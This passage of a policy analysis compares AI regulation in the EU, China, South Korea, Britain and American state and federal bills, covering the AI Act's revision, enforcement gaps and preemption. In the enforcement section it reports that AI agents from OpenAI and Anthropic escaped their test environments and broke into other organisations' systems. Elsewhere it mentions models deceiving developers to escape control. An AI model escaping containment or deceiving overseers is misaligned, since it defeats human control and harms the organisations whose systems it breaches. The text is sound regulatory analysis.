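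The next Dialogue could start to fill it, because its co-chairs must seek agreement on priorities for international AI governance. But governments still disagree on what form the institutions should take. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models.

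## AI laws in force in the European Union and China

No international body can yet inspect a developer, so the binding rules on AI come from national governments or, in Europe, from the European Union. The EU and China have regulated AI the longest, and they began with opposite approaches. The EU spent years on one broad statute, the AI Act, while China issued a series of narrower rules, each covering one kind of system.

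The Carnegie Endowment compared the EU's and China's approaches in 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. It called a law horizontal if it covers AI across all uses, and vertical if it covers one use or one type of system. The EU's approach was mainly horizontal and China's mainly vertical, but neither was purely so. The European draft set broad requirements and left standards bodies, courts and national regulators to decide how they applied to each use. China wrote separate rules, but several of them required developers to file their algorithms in the same registry.

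The researchers also warned that European regulators might interpret the law differently from one another or lack the capacity to enforce it, and that industry might dominate the standards bodies. China, they warned, might end up with a patchwork of rules that was expensive to follow. Three years later, some of these warnings can be checked.

### How the AI Act sorts systems and models

The Act sorts AI systems by use into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's guide *AI Act*. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery, can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Their makers must manage the risks, document the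 system, allow for human oversight and show that it complies before they sell it. Systems at the third level only have to be disclosed as AI, so chatbots must be identified as AI and deepfakes must be labeled. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which has no specific duties.

The Act lists certain sensitive uses of AI as high-risk, such as hiring, credit, education and policing. AI is also high-risk in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, toys and lifts. The provider of an AI scribe that only drafts notes may therefore have few duties under the Act, while a scribe that suggests a diagnosis could count as a medical device and so as high-risk.

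General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because a developer cannot know everything its customers will do with a model. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and the Council and Parliament added one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under an open licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model belongs to the most advanced class.

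That class consists of models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to it. Developers of these models must also test them, protect them from theft, report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with chemical or biological weapons. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

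A voluntary code of practice explains how to carry out these duties in more detail than the Act does, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to the IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025). Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

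Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find its own way to show compliance. The code is therefore separable from the Act, because the Commission could rewrite it without changing the legal duties, which also apply to firms that decline the code. Mueller and Yoo compared private standards with regulation as alternatives. The European code combines them, since the threat of a fine gives developers a reason to follow a voluntary document.

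### One law, many enforcers

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems. Legislators moved the boundary in 2026, and it now runs as follows:

| What the authority supervises | Who enforces the Act |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Most systems built by the model's own developer or its corporate group | AI Office |
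| Systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms or search engines | AI Office |
| Other systems, and most deployers | National authorities |
| A developer's own systems for critical infrastructure, courts, policing, border control or banking, and its AI in regulated products | National authorities, including sector regulators |
| Systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

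Under the EU AI Act, a country can appoint one market surveillance authority or several. ADAPT's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from an Irish research centre, lists 72 regulators with duties under the Act in 30 countries (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A European AI Board brings the member states together, but researchers consider its role limited to advice and coordination, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

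If a French hospital buys an AI scribe from a small company that built it on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model, while French authorities supervise the scribe and the hospital. If OpenAI built and sold the scribe itself, the AI Office would supervise the scribe too, unless it counted as a regulated medical device. The hospital would stay under French supervision either way. The French data protection authority also has jurisdiction because the scribe records patients, so one wrong note could concern three authorities.

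Complaint channels are divided in the same way. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that members of the public can complain to the AI Office about systems it supervises, but not about a developer's breach of the duties on general-purpose models. A firm that builds on a model can complain about those breaches through a separate channel, and staff can report anonymously through a third. In the French example, the patient who found the error could not use the AI Office's complaint tool against OpenAI's model, but the scribe's maker could complain if it suspected that OpenAI had broken the rules.

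EU member states had until August 2025 to name their national authorities. Fifteen months later, 16 of the 27 had not finished, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named none, and the other ten had made only provisional choices. These delays support the Carnegie warning about capacity. However, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models by itself, so it can investigate their developers even where a country has named no authority.

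### Where the Act meets other laws

EU lawmakers wanted one framework for AI, but existing EU law already covered much of what AI systems do. Data protection law, for example, generally forbids firms to use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health, without a special justification. A hospital needs such data to check whether its AI scribe makes more mistakes with patients from one ethnic group. The original Act allowed makers of high-risk systems to use it to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the Act, extended this permission to deployers and to makers of other systems. They may use the data only if nothing else, including artificial or anonymised data, would work, and they must delete it afterwards.

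Makers of products such as medical devices must satisfy both the AI Act and product safety law, which overlap. The revision created two ways to reduce this duplication. First, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where an existing product law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be reduced. Second, legislators moved machinery out of most of the Act, and the Commission will instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. If the Commission is late, machinery will lack the AI-specific requirements that the Act would have imposed.

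Platform law also overlaps with the AI Act. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms and search engines assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. In January 2026 the Commission used it to open an investigation of X after manipulated sexual images made with the Grok chatbot appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Act did not then ban systems that make such images. The 2026 revision added a ban, which took effect on 2 December. The Digital Services Act thus gave officials a way to act about eleven months before the AI Act did, which supports the polycentric case for overlap.

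The Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so both laws now apply to it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface argues that neither law can replace the other, because platform law covers how ChatGPT works and how people use it but not how a developer trains the model (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Böswald worries most that the Commission's two enforcement teams are not connected, and proposes a shared method of rating risks as a remedy.

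The revision makes that connection harder in one respect. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, officials may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the platform team learns of a dangerous flaw in ChatGPT, the AI Office can demand the same information itself, but it first needs to know what to ask for. Britain's financial reform had given the knowledge to one institution and the power to act to another. The EU's legal barrier separates two teams within the same institution, so merging authorities would not remove it.

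### What the 2026 revision changed

The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package to simplify the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026. The law, dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems would have applied.

| Subject | Original Act | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
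| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Extra time until 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
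| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must aim for a sufficient level | Firms must support learning, with no guaranteed level |
| AI Office's control over systems | Systems whose maker also developed the model | Also systems by other firms in the same group and those in very large platforms |

The main reason for the delay was that other institutions had not finished their work. Technical standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific tests, and a firm that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. So far the documented problem is a shortage of standards, rather than the weak, industry-written standards that Carnegie's researchers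 had feared.

The high-risk duties therefore depended on the statute, the standards and the national authorities all being in place. The statute came first and could not work without the other two. In Simon's terms, legislators had finished a block that was not yet stable. Although the Act was a single law, the problem stayed within the high-risk duties. The rules on general-purpose models and the transparency duties went ahead in August 2026 because neither needed the missing standards.

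Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's proposal to make the new dates depend on whether the standards were ready. This would have tied the parts more closely, but legislators also rejected it and set fixed dates in the final law. A conditional date would have spared firms from duties they could not interpret, but it would have let a slow standards body postpone a law. With fixed dates, firms know when to be ready, though they may again have little time to learn what the tests are.

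Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought more time. Calling the changes cosmetic is fair for the high-risk rules, most of which survived with later dates, but less so for the rest of the revision. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators also added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement. The AI Office can now inspect a firm's premises in the EU, order access to its systems and make the firm's commitments binding.

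### Four months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, a year after the developers' duties began. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. The first covered security, independent testing and how developers monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

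Another set concerned the summer's escapes, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both firms as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was studying the replies.

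The Act may not cover these cases, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the escaped agents were in testing. The drafters wanted to protect research and did not foresee that a model could cause harm outside the laboratory before anyone had sold it. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, but some lawyers think it covers only models already on sale. A court may have to decide, and until then the firms do not know exactly what the law requires of their laboratories.

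The AI Office also has few staff. It added 38 for enforcement, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and Uuk, summarising the New York Times, puts its AI safety unit at about 40. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, as Lawfare notes. The revised Act requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

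### China's sequence of rules

China's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. They cover software that chooses what people see online, sets prices or assigns work to delivery drivers. Providers must "vigorously disseminate positive energy", an official phrase for content the authorities consider uplifting. They must also avoid price discrimination and excessive workloads. Rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, followed in January 2023 and require consent from people whose faces or voices a system alters.

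After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese officials wrote a third set of rules, for generative AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and make providers responsible for the legality of their training data and their services' output. The fourth set, in force since September 2025, requires visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find one.

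Several ministries issued each set of rules together, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in the lead. The rules also share an algorithm registry, which the recommendation rules created and the next two sets reused. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm there, describing how it works and assessing its risks. Carnegie's researchers called the registry a horizontal element in a vertical system, because officials could use one database to learn about systems under different rules. Without it, each new set of rules would have needed its own way of finding the firms it covered.

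The shared registry could also make checks fail under all of the rules at once, because a provider's false description of its algorithm would mislead every official who relies on it. Generative services therefore also face a separate security assessment and filing. The CAC reported that 302 had completed this filing by the end of 2024. An application that only calls a model already on that list can use a simpler local registration, and 105 did so that year. This puts most of the checking on the model's supplier, which is consistent with Tsoy's supply-chain model, and small firms do not have to prove again what the supplier has already shown.

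China's rules, like the European ones, are written around products and do not cover the period when only the developer has the model. The generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The measures would therefore not cover an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory during testing, although other laws, such as those on computer crime, could still apply.

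China has discussed a comprehensive AI law since at least 2023, and the State Council, its cabinet, put a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred only to legislation for the healthy development of AI. This could still include a single law, but the plan set no date for one. Legislators did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the article took effect in January 2026. It supports research and calls for ethical norms and better risk monitoring, but gives firms few specific duties. Carnegie's researchers had thought that China's separate AI rules might become the basis for a broader law, as earlier internet rules had for the Cybersecurity Law. So far, China still regulates AI mainly through the separate rules.

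The EU has one main AI law and dozens of enforcers, while China has several sets of rules and one lead regulator. Europe is therefore more centralised than China in its legislation but less so in its enforcement. The parts of China's system also depend on a shared registry, and Europe's high-risk rules depend on shared technical standards.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea followed Europe in passing a broad AI law, but its law is much lighter. The framework act merged 19 bills, passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. Firms must tell users when a product uses generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least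 the first year. The science ministry both runs the act and promotes the industry. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, combining duties in this way weakens the search for evidence.

Britain has no general AI statute. In a 2023 white paper the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and a right to challenge decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. This approach is quick because the regulators already have staff and legal powers, but some products fall between regulators' remits, as AI scribes have in England. The Grok images exposed another gap. The communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, but said the law did not let it investigate the separate Grok service in the same way.

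The Korean example shows that a broad law need not be strict. Korean developers work under a single framework, as European ones do, but the fines they risk are hundreds of times smaller. Britain has no such framework, yet its data protection regulator can fine firms up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover.

### Speed, revision and cost

China's method put rules in place sooner:

| Rules | First draft | First duties in force | Months |
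|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | February 2025 | 46 |
| EU revision of the Act | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 |
| China, recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 7 |
| China, synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 12 |
| China, generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| China, labelling | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |

China had binding rules on one kind of algorithm while the EU was still negotiating its draft AI Act. Yet China took about four years to put all four sets of its rules in place, roughly as long as the EU needed for its first duties, and the European law covers many more uses. The whole Act will not apply until August 2028, more than seven years after the first draft. Part of the difference is political, because Chinese ministries can issue these rules themselves, whereas the AI Act had to pass an elected parliament and a council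 of 27 governments, which together took three years.

China also revised a rule quickly. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody can do for billions of pages. The final version, issued three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy. But officials can also tighten rules that quickly, and Carnegie's researchers noted that vague Chinese requirements let regulators demand whatever changes they wish.

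The European revision took eight months, which is quick for the EU, and left firms six days to spare. Until then, a company with a hiring tool did not know whether its duties would begin in August 2026 or much later. Companies that bet on a delay saved money that others spent preparing on time, so repeated postponements would encourage firms to wait. The EU can make smaller adjustments faster, because the Commission can amend some of the Act's lists and issue guidelines without a new statute.

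The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that, for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or between 5% and 9% of the price in total. The 2026 revision attributes a heavier burden than expected to the late standards and national authorities, but gives no new figure. Chinese providers' costs come partly from repetition. A firm with a public chatbot may have to file its algorithm, file the service and label its output, each under a different procedure. Carnegie's warning about an expensive patchwork was reasonable, though officials have reduced some of the duplication through simpler registration for applications.

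### The limits of comparing a few countries

These comparisons cannot show which approach makes AI safer. Nobody has counted harms in the same way in all four places, and Europe's high-risk rules have not begun to apply. The four places also differ in much more than the form of their laws. For example, China censors online speech and has several frontier developers, while the EU has a few strong developers and mostly regulates foreign ones. With four cases and at least as many differences between them, a researcher could attribute any result to almost any cause.

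The two systems are also unevenly documented. The EU publishes the reasons for its laws, and members of its parliament complain openly when governments miss deadlines. Chinese officials announce how many services have completed their filings but say much less about applications they reject or rules that fail. Counting documented contradictions would therefore make the European system look worse even if both systems had the same number of contradictions.

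The new European dates may allow a better test. In December 2027, makers of hiring software will face high-risk duties in France, while Britain has no equivalent law today. If Britain still has none by then, researchers could measure how often the same products wrongly reject qualified applicants in each country, before and after the change. As with California and Texas, the comparison would understate the law's effect if a maker sold the same improved version in both countries, so researchers would first have to find out which firms sell different versions in each.

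## American state laws and the bills before Congress

American states already regulate frontier developers, but their rules are mostly the same. This makes it difficult for researchers to compare places with different rules now instead of waiting for Europe's. In Congress, two members published a large federal framework in June 2026, took a smaller bill from it in July, and have since disagreed over a revision. Their drafts show what happens when legislators split up a framework.

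### Three states, one template

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All three make the larger developers publish a safety framework, and all three require reports of serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, set out the differences:

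| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Filing on ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

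The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the same three laws and finds that they share core requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to collect information that later policy will need, instead of limiting what developers may build.

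A developer subject to all three state laws can comply by meeting the strictest version of each duty. It can write one framework, report every serious incident within 72 hours and any that threatens lives within 24, hire an auditor once a year and file its ownership details. Critics call the laws a patchwork, but the remaining burden is mostly sending similar documents to different offices. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the three laws' transparency provisions as substantially identical.

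Laws conflict only when one forbids what another demands. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Some online safety laws require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information that could verify it. The three frontier laws have no known conflict of that kind. "Patchwork" fits state AI law as a whole much better. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

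The three states use one template, so their laws share the same gaps, which critics of a patchwork of state laws overlook. Their definitions of a critical incident generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or lost property, although they also count a model that deceives its developer to escape control. If a model escaped its developer's control without deceiving or hurting anyone, the developer might not have to tell any of the three states. The template also lets a developer comply with very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which satisfies California's law with a bare framework that describes its safety work in general terms. A second and third state with the same requirement will receive the same document.

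Illinois adds the only new instrument, an annual audit, but Bullock doubts that it will work as written. The law requires only that auditors be competent and follow generally accepted standards, and it gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. Bullock blames the state's limited capacity to run a technical programme for companies based elsewhere rather than the drafting.

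Connecticut took a narrower approach to frontier models. SB 5 covers many AI topics, but its frontier provisions concentrate on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers. California and Illinois require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and make developers give staff an anonymous internal channel. New York requires incident reports without protecting whistleblowers, Connecticut protects whistleblowers but does not require the reports, and most states do neither. A designer would have trouble using these differences to compare the two measures, because most of the relevant employees live in California, whose law protects them whatever other states do, and each developer is likely to run one safety programme for the whole country.

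If developers run a single national compliance programme, the strictest state in effect regulates them all. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) raises the possibility of a "de facto" national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among states and other countries on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. How California carries out SB 53 therefore matters well beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out.

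### A 269-page draft and the bill cut from it

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Besides rules for frontier developers, the 269-page, 45-section draft covered AI lessons in schools, labour market data, cybersecurity and a requirement to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors assembled much of it from separate bipartisan bills.

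The draft was therefore a single bill made of separable parts. Congress could drop the school provisions without weakening incident reporting, because neither part depends on the other. Combining many provisions can still help a bill pass, because members who care about one title may vote for the whole package.

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In seven weeks they had changed much more than the length:

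| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $50 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations, with any revenue |
| Critical incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Within 72 hours |
| A model that deceives its developer | Not a reportable incident in itself | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
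| Outside checks | Licensed verifier every six months for large developers | Annual audit for large developers, with a licensed verifier as well for the largest |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Commerce secretary |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting breaches of federal AI law | None |
| Money for the federal overseer | $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 | None |
| Effect on state law | Three-year ban on laws that specifically regulate model development | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports, with no end date |

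The June figures for revenue and reporting come from the Future of Privacy Forum, and the budget figure comes from Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The July bill's definition of an incident combines the broader parts of earlier definitions. It includes a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, as the June draft does, and deception, as the state laws do.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and report incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years, must also publish a framework and pass an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must continuously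 retain a licensed independent verification organisation. Because each upper tier requires both the revenue and the spending, a developer that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would remain in the lowest tier.

The bill allows officials to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not to lower them. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

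The verifiers would judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as a level that the model's expected benefits outweigh. Suppose two models each carry a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $1 billion. A model worth $5 billion to society would pass and one worth $500 million would fail. The test allows more risk from more useful models, and a verifier would have to estimate benefits that nobody can measure before release.

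A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Similarly, regulators in Bova and colleagues' payment scheme forfeit their fee if they miss an offender. Both penalties depend on somebody discovering the failure. The bill also requires an annual federal report on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. In an endorsement of the bill on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argues that a competitive market of accountable verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules.

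### A power to stop models, and a gap in who warns

The largest addition is the power to suspend. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could stop or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. To qualify, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

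A developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Penalties for ignoring an order would be up to $10 million a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting the full term of a provisional order could cost $450 million. Wilful defiance would be a crime. The bill also covers internal use, so it would apply before release, a period that European and Chinese rules largely leave out.

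The bill guarantees that the secretary will be warned of an imminent catastrophic risk only when the developer is in the top tier, where a licensed verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers have no such verifier. Their incident reports would go to a new under secretary for AI security, and no provision in the summary requires the under secretary to pass a warning on. Both officials would work in the Commerce Department, which avoids the British mistake of separating the people who know about a danger from those with the power to act on it. But the secretary would appoint the under secretary, so a reluctant or captured secretary could weaken both detection and enforcement. This section of the bill would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

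### The whistleblower title

The July bill kept the June draft's incident reporting but dropped its protection for whistleblowers, who could help enforce that reporting. As the earlier example showed, the two measures make each other more valuable, so dropping one can also weaken the other.

The loss may be smaller in this case because the protection was weak. The June draft covered only employees who reported a breach of federal law, whom state law, including California's, already protects. Bullock calls this narrow coverage a serious defect. The draft did not protect someone who revealed a serious danger that broke no law, and Bullock thinks such cases are quite likely, since legal development could create national security risks. Bullock prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect employees who tell the government about a substantial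 and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.

Restoring the June wording would therefore mainly help employees in states with weaker laws, while Grassley's wording would help employees at every developer. The July bill explicitly limits state law only on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so state whistleblower protections would probably survive. A developer might still argue that an internal channel for reporting risks, like the one Connecticut requires, is a form of incident reporting.

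### When preemption outlives the duties

Republican support for the June draft depended on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Bullock thought this was too large a concession. The draft barred any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier preemption statute has used that phrase, so it was unclear how courts would read it. A rule on how companies offer chatbots would probably have survived, but one that required changes to a model's training might not have. Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal duty replaces only the state duties that serve the same purpose.

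The July bill came much closer to that. It barred new state duties in the three areas where it created federal ones, and preserved general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and rules for states' own purchasing. But it removed the three-year limit. The word "new" also made it unclear whether the bar covered California's law, which was already in force. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, though a court would not have to agree.

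The more serious fault is that none of the bill's nine sections deals with severability, meaning which parts of a law survive if a court strikes down another part. American courts usually remove the invalid part and keep whatever can still operate. A court could therefore strike down the federal transparency and audit duties but leave the preemption of state law in place. States could not then fill the gap, and developers would have no such duties under federal or state law.

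An ordinary severability clause would not solve this, because it directs the court to keep the rest of the law, including the preemption. Congress would need a clause ending preemption in any area where a court strikes down the federal duties.

To illustrate the clause's possible effect, suppose state duties are worth 3 units, federal duties are worth 5, and courts have an even chance of striking down the federal ones. If preemption would survive that ruling, the federal law is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 that the states already provide. If preemption would end with the duties, the average is 4. In this example, the clause makes replacing the state laws worthwhile whatever the chance of defeat in court, whereas without it that chance must be below 40%.

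This assumes that the state laws would survive. The sponsors copied some of the federal transparency wording almost exactly from California's law, so a ruling that compulsory publication violates free speech would threaten both. The clause would matter most if a court objected to something only the federal law contained, such as how much rule-writing power Congress gave an official. It would also leave states free to write a narrower duty that might satisfy the court.

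### Which version is current

Accounts of the FRONTIER Act from the same week describe different preemption rules because several versions are in circulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the panel on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit is in the June draft, but H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has no time limit. H.R. 9925 was still in committee as of September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

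On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not yet released the full text. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the leading bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, displaces stronger state laws. That is true of the revision, but the July text still contains the stricter preemption clause. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce one of the two versions again.

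A floor also solves most of the severability problem. If a court struck down the federal duties, almost any state law would be stronger than what remained, as long as the final text compares state laws with the duties still in force. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but only when someone has been hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control. Congress would have to say whether judges should compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

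### Three bills in December

The revised FRONTIER Act now has two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. It is the only one of the bills with a Republican backer, Maloy. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

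| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Liability | No new regime reported | No new regime reported | Developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties |
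| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills differ most when the evidence is unclear. If evaluators could reach a firm verdict on only seven of ten models, MONITOR would delay the other three because it requires approval before sale. FRONTIER would allow them to go on sale unless the secretary found that a catastrophe was imminent. MONITOR would therefore delay more harmless products and allow fewer dangerous ones, as in the earlier comparison of one approval with two.

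The SAFE AI Act goes further than either. Its regulator could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources that go into developing them, and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that such requirements could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill's instruments also depend on one another, because evaluators inside the company would supply evidence for the safety standard, for an order to block release and, if a court later needed it, for a liability claim.

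The bill's weakness is its timetable. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would lack the inspectors who might find a reason to stop it. State laws could partly fill the gap, since the bill leaves stronger ones in place and California already receives incident reports. Federal officials would have to obtain those reports from the state, however. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by two to six months, they would pass today's best models long before inspections began.

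### The case for one national statute

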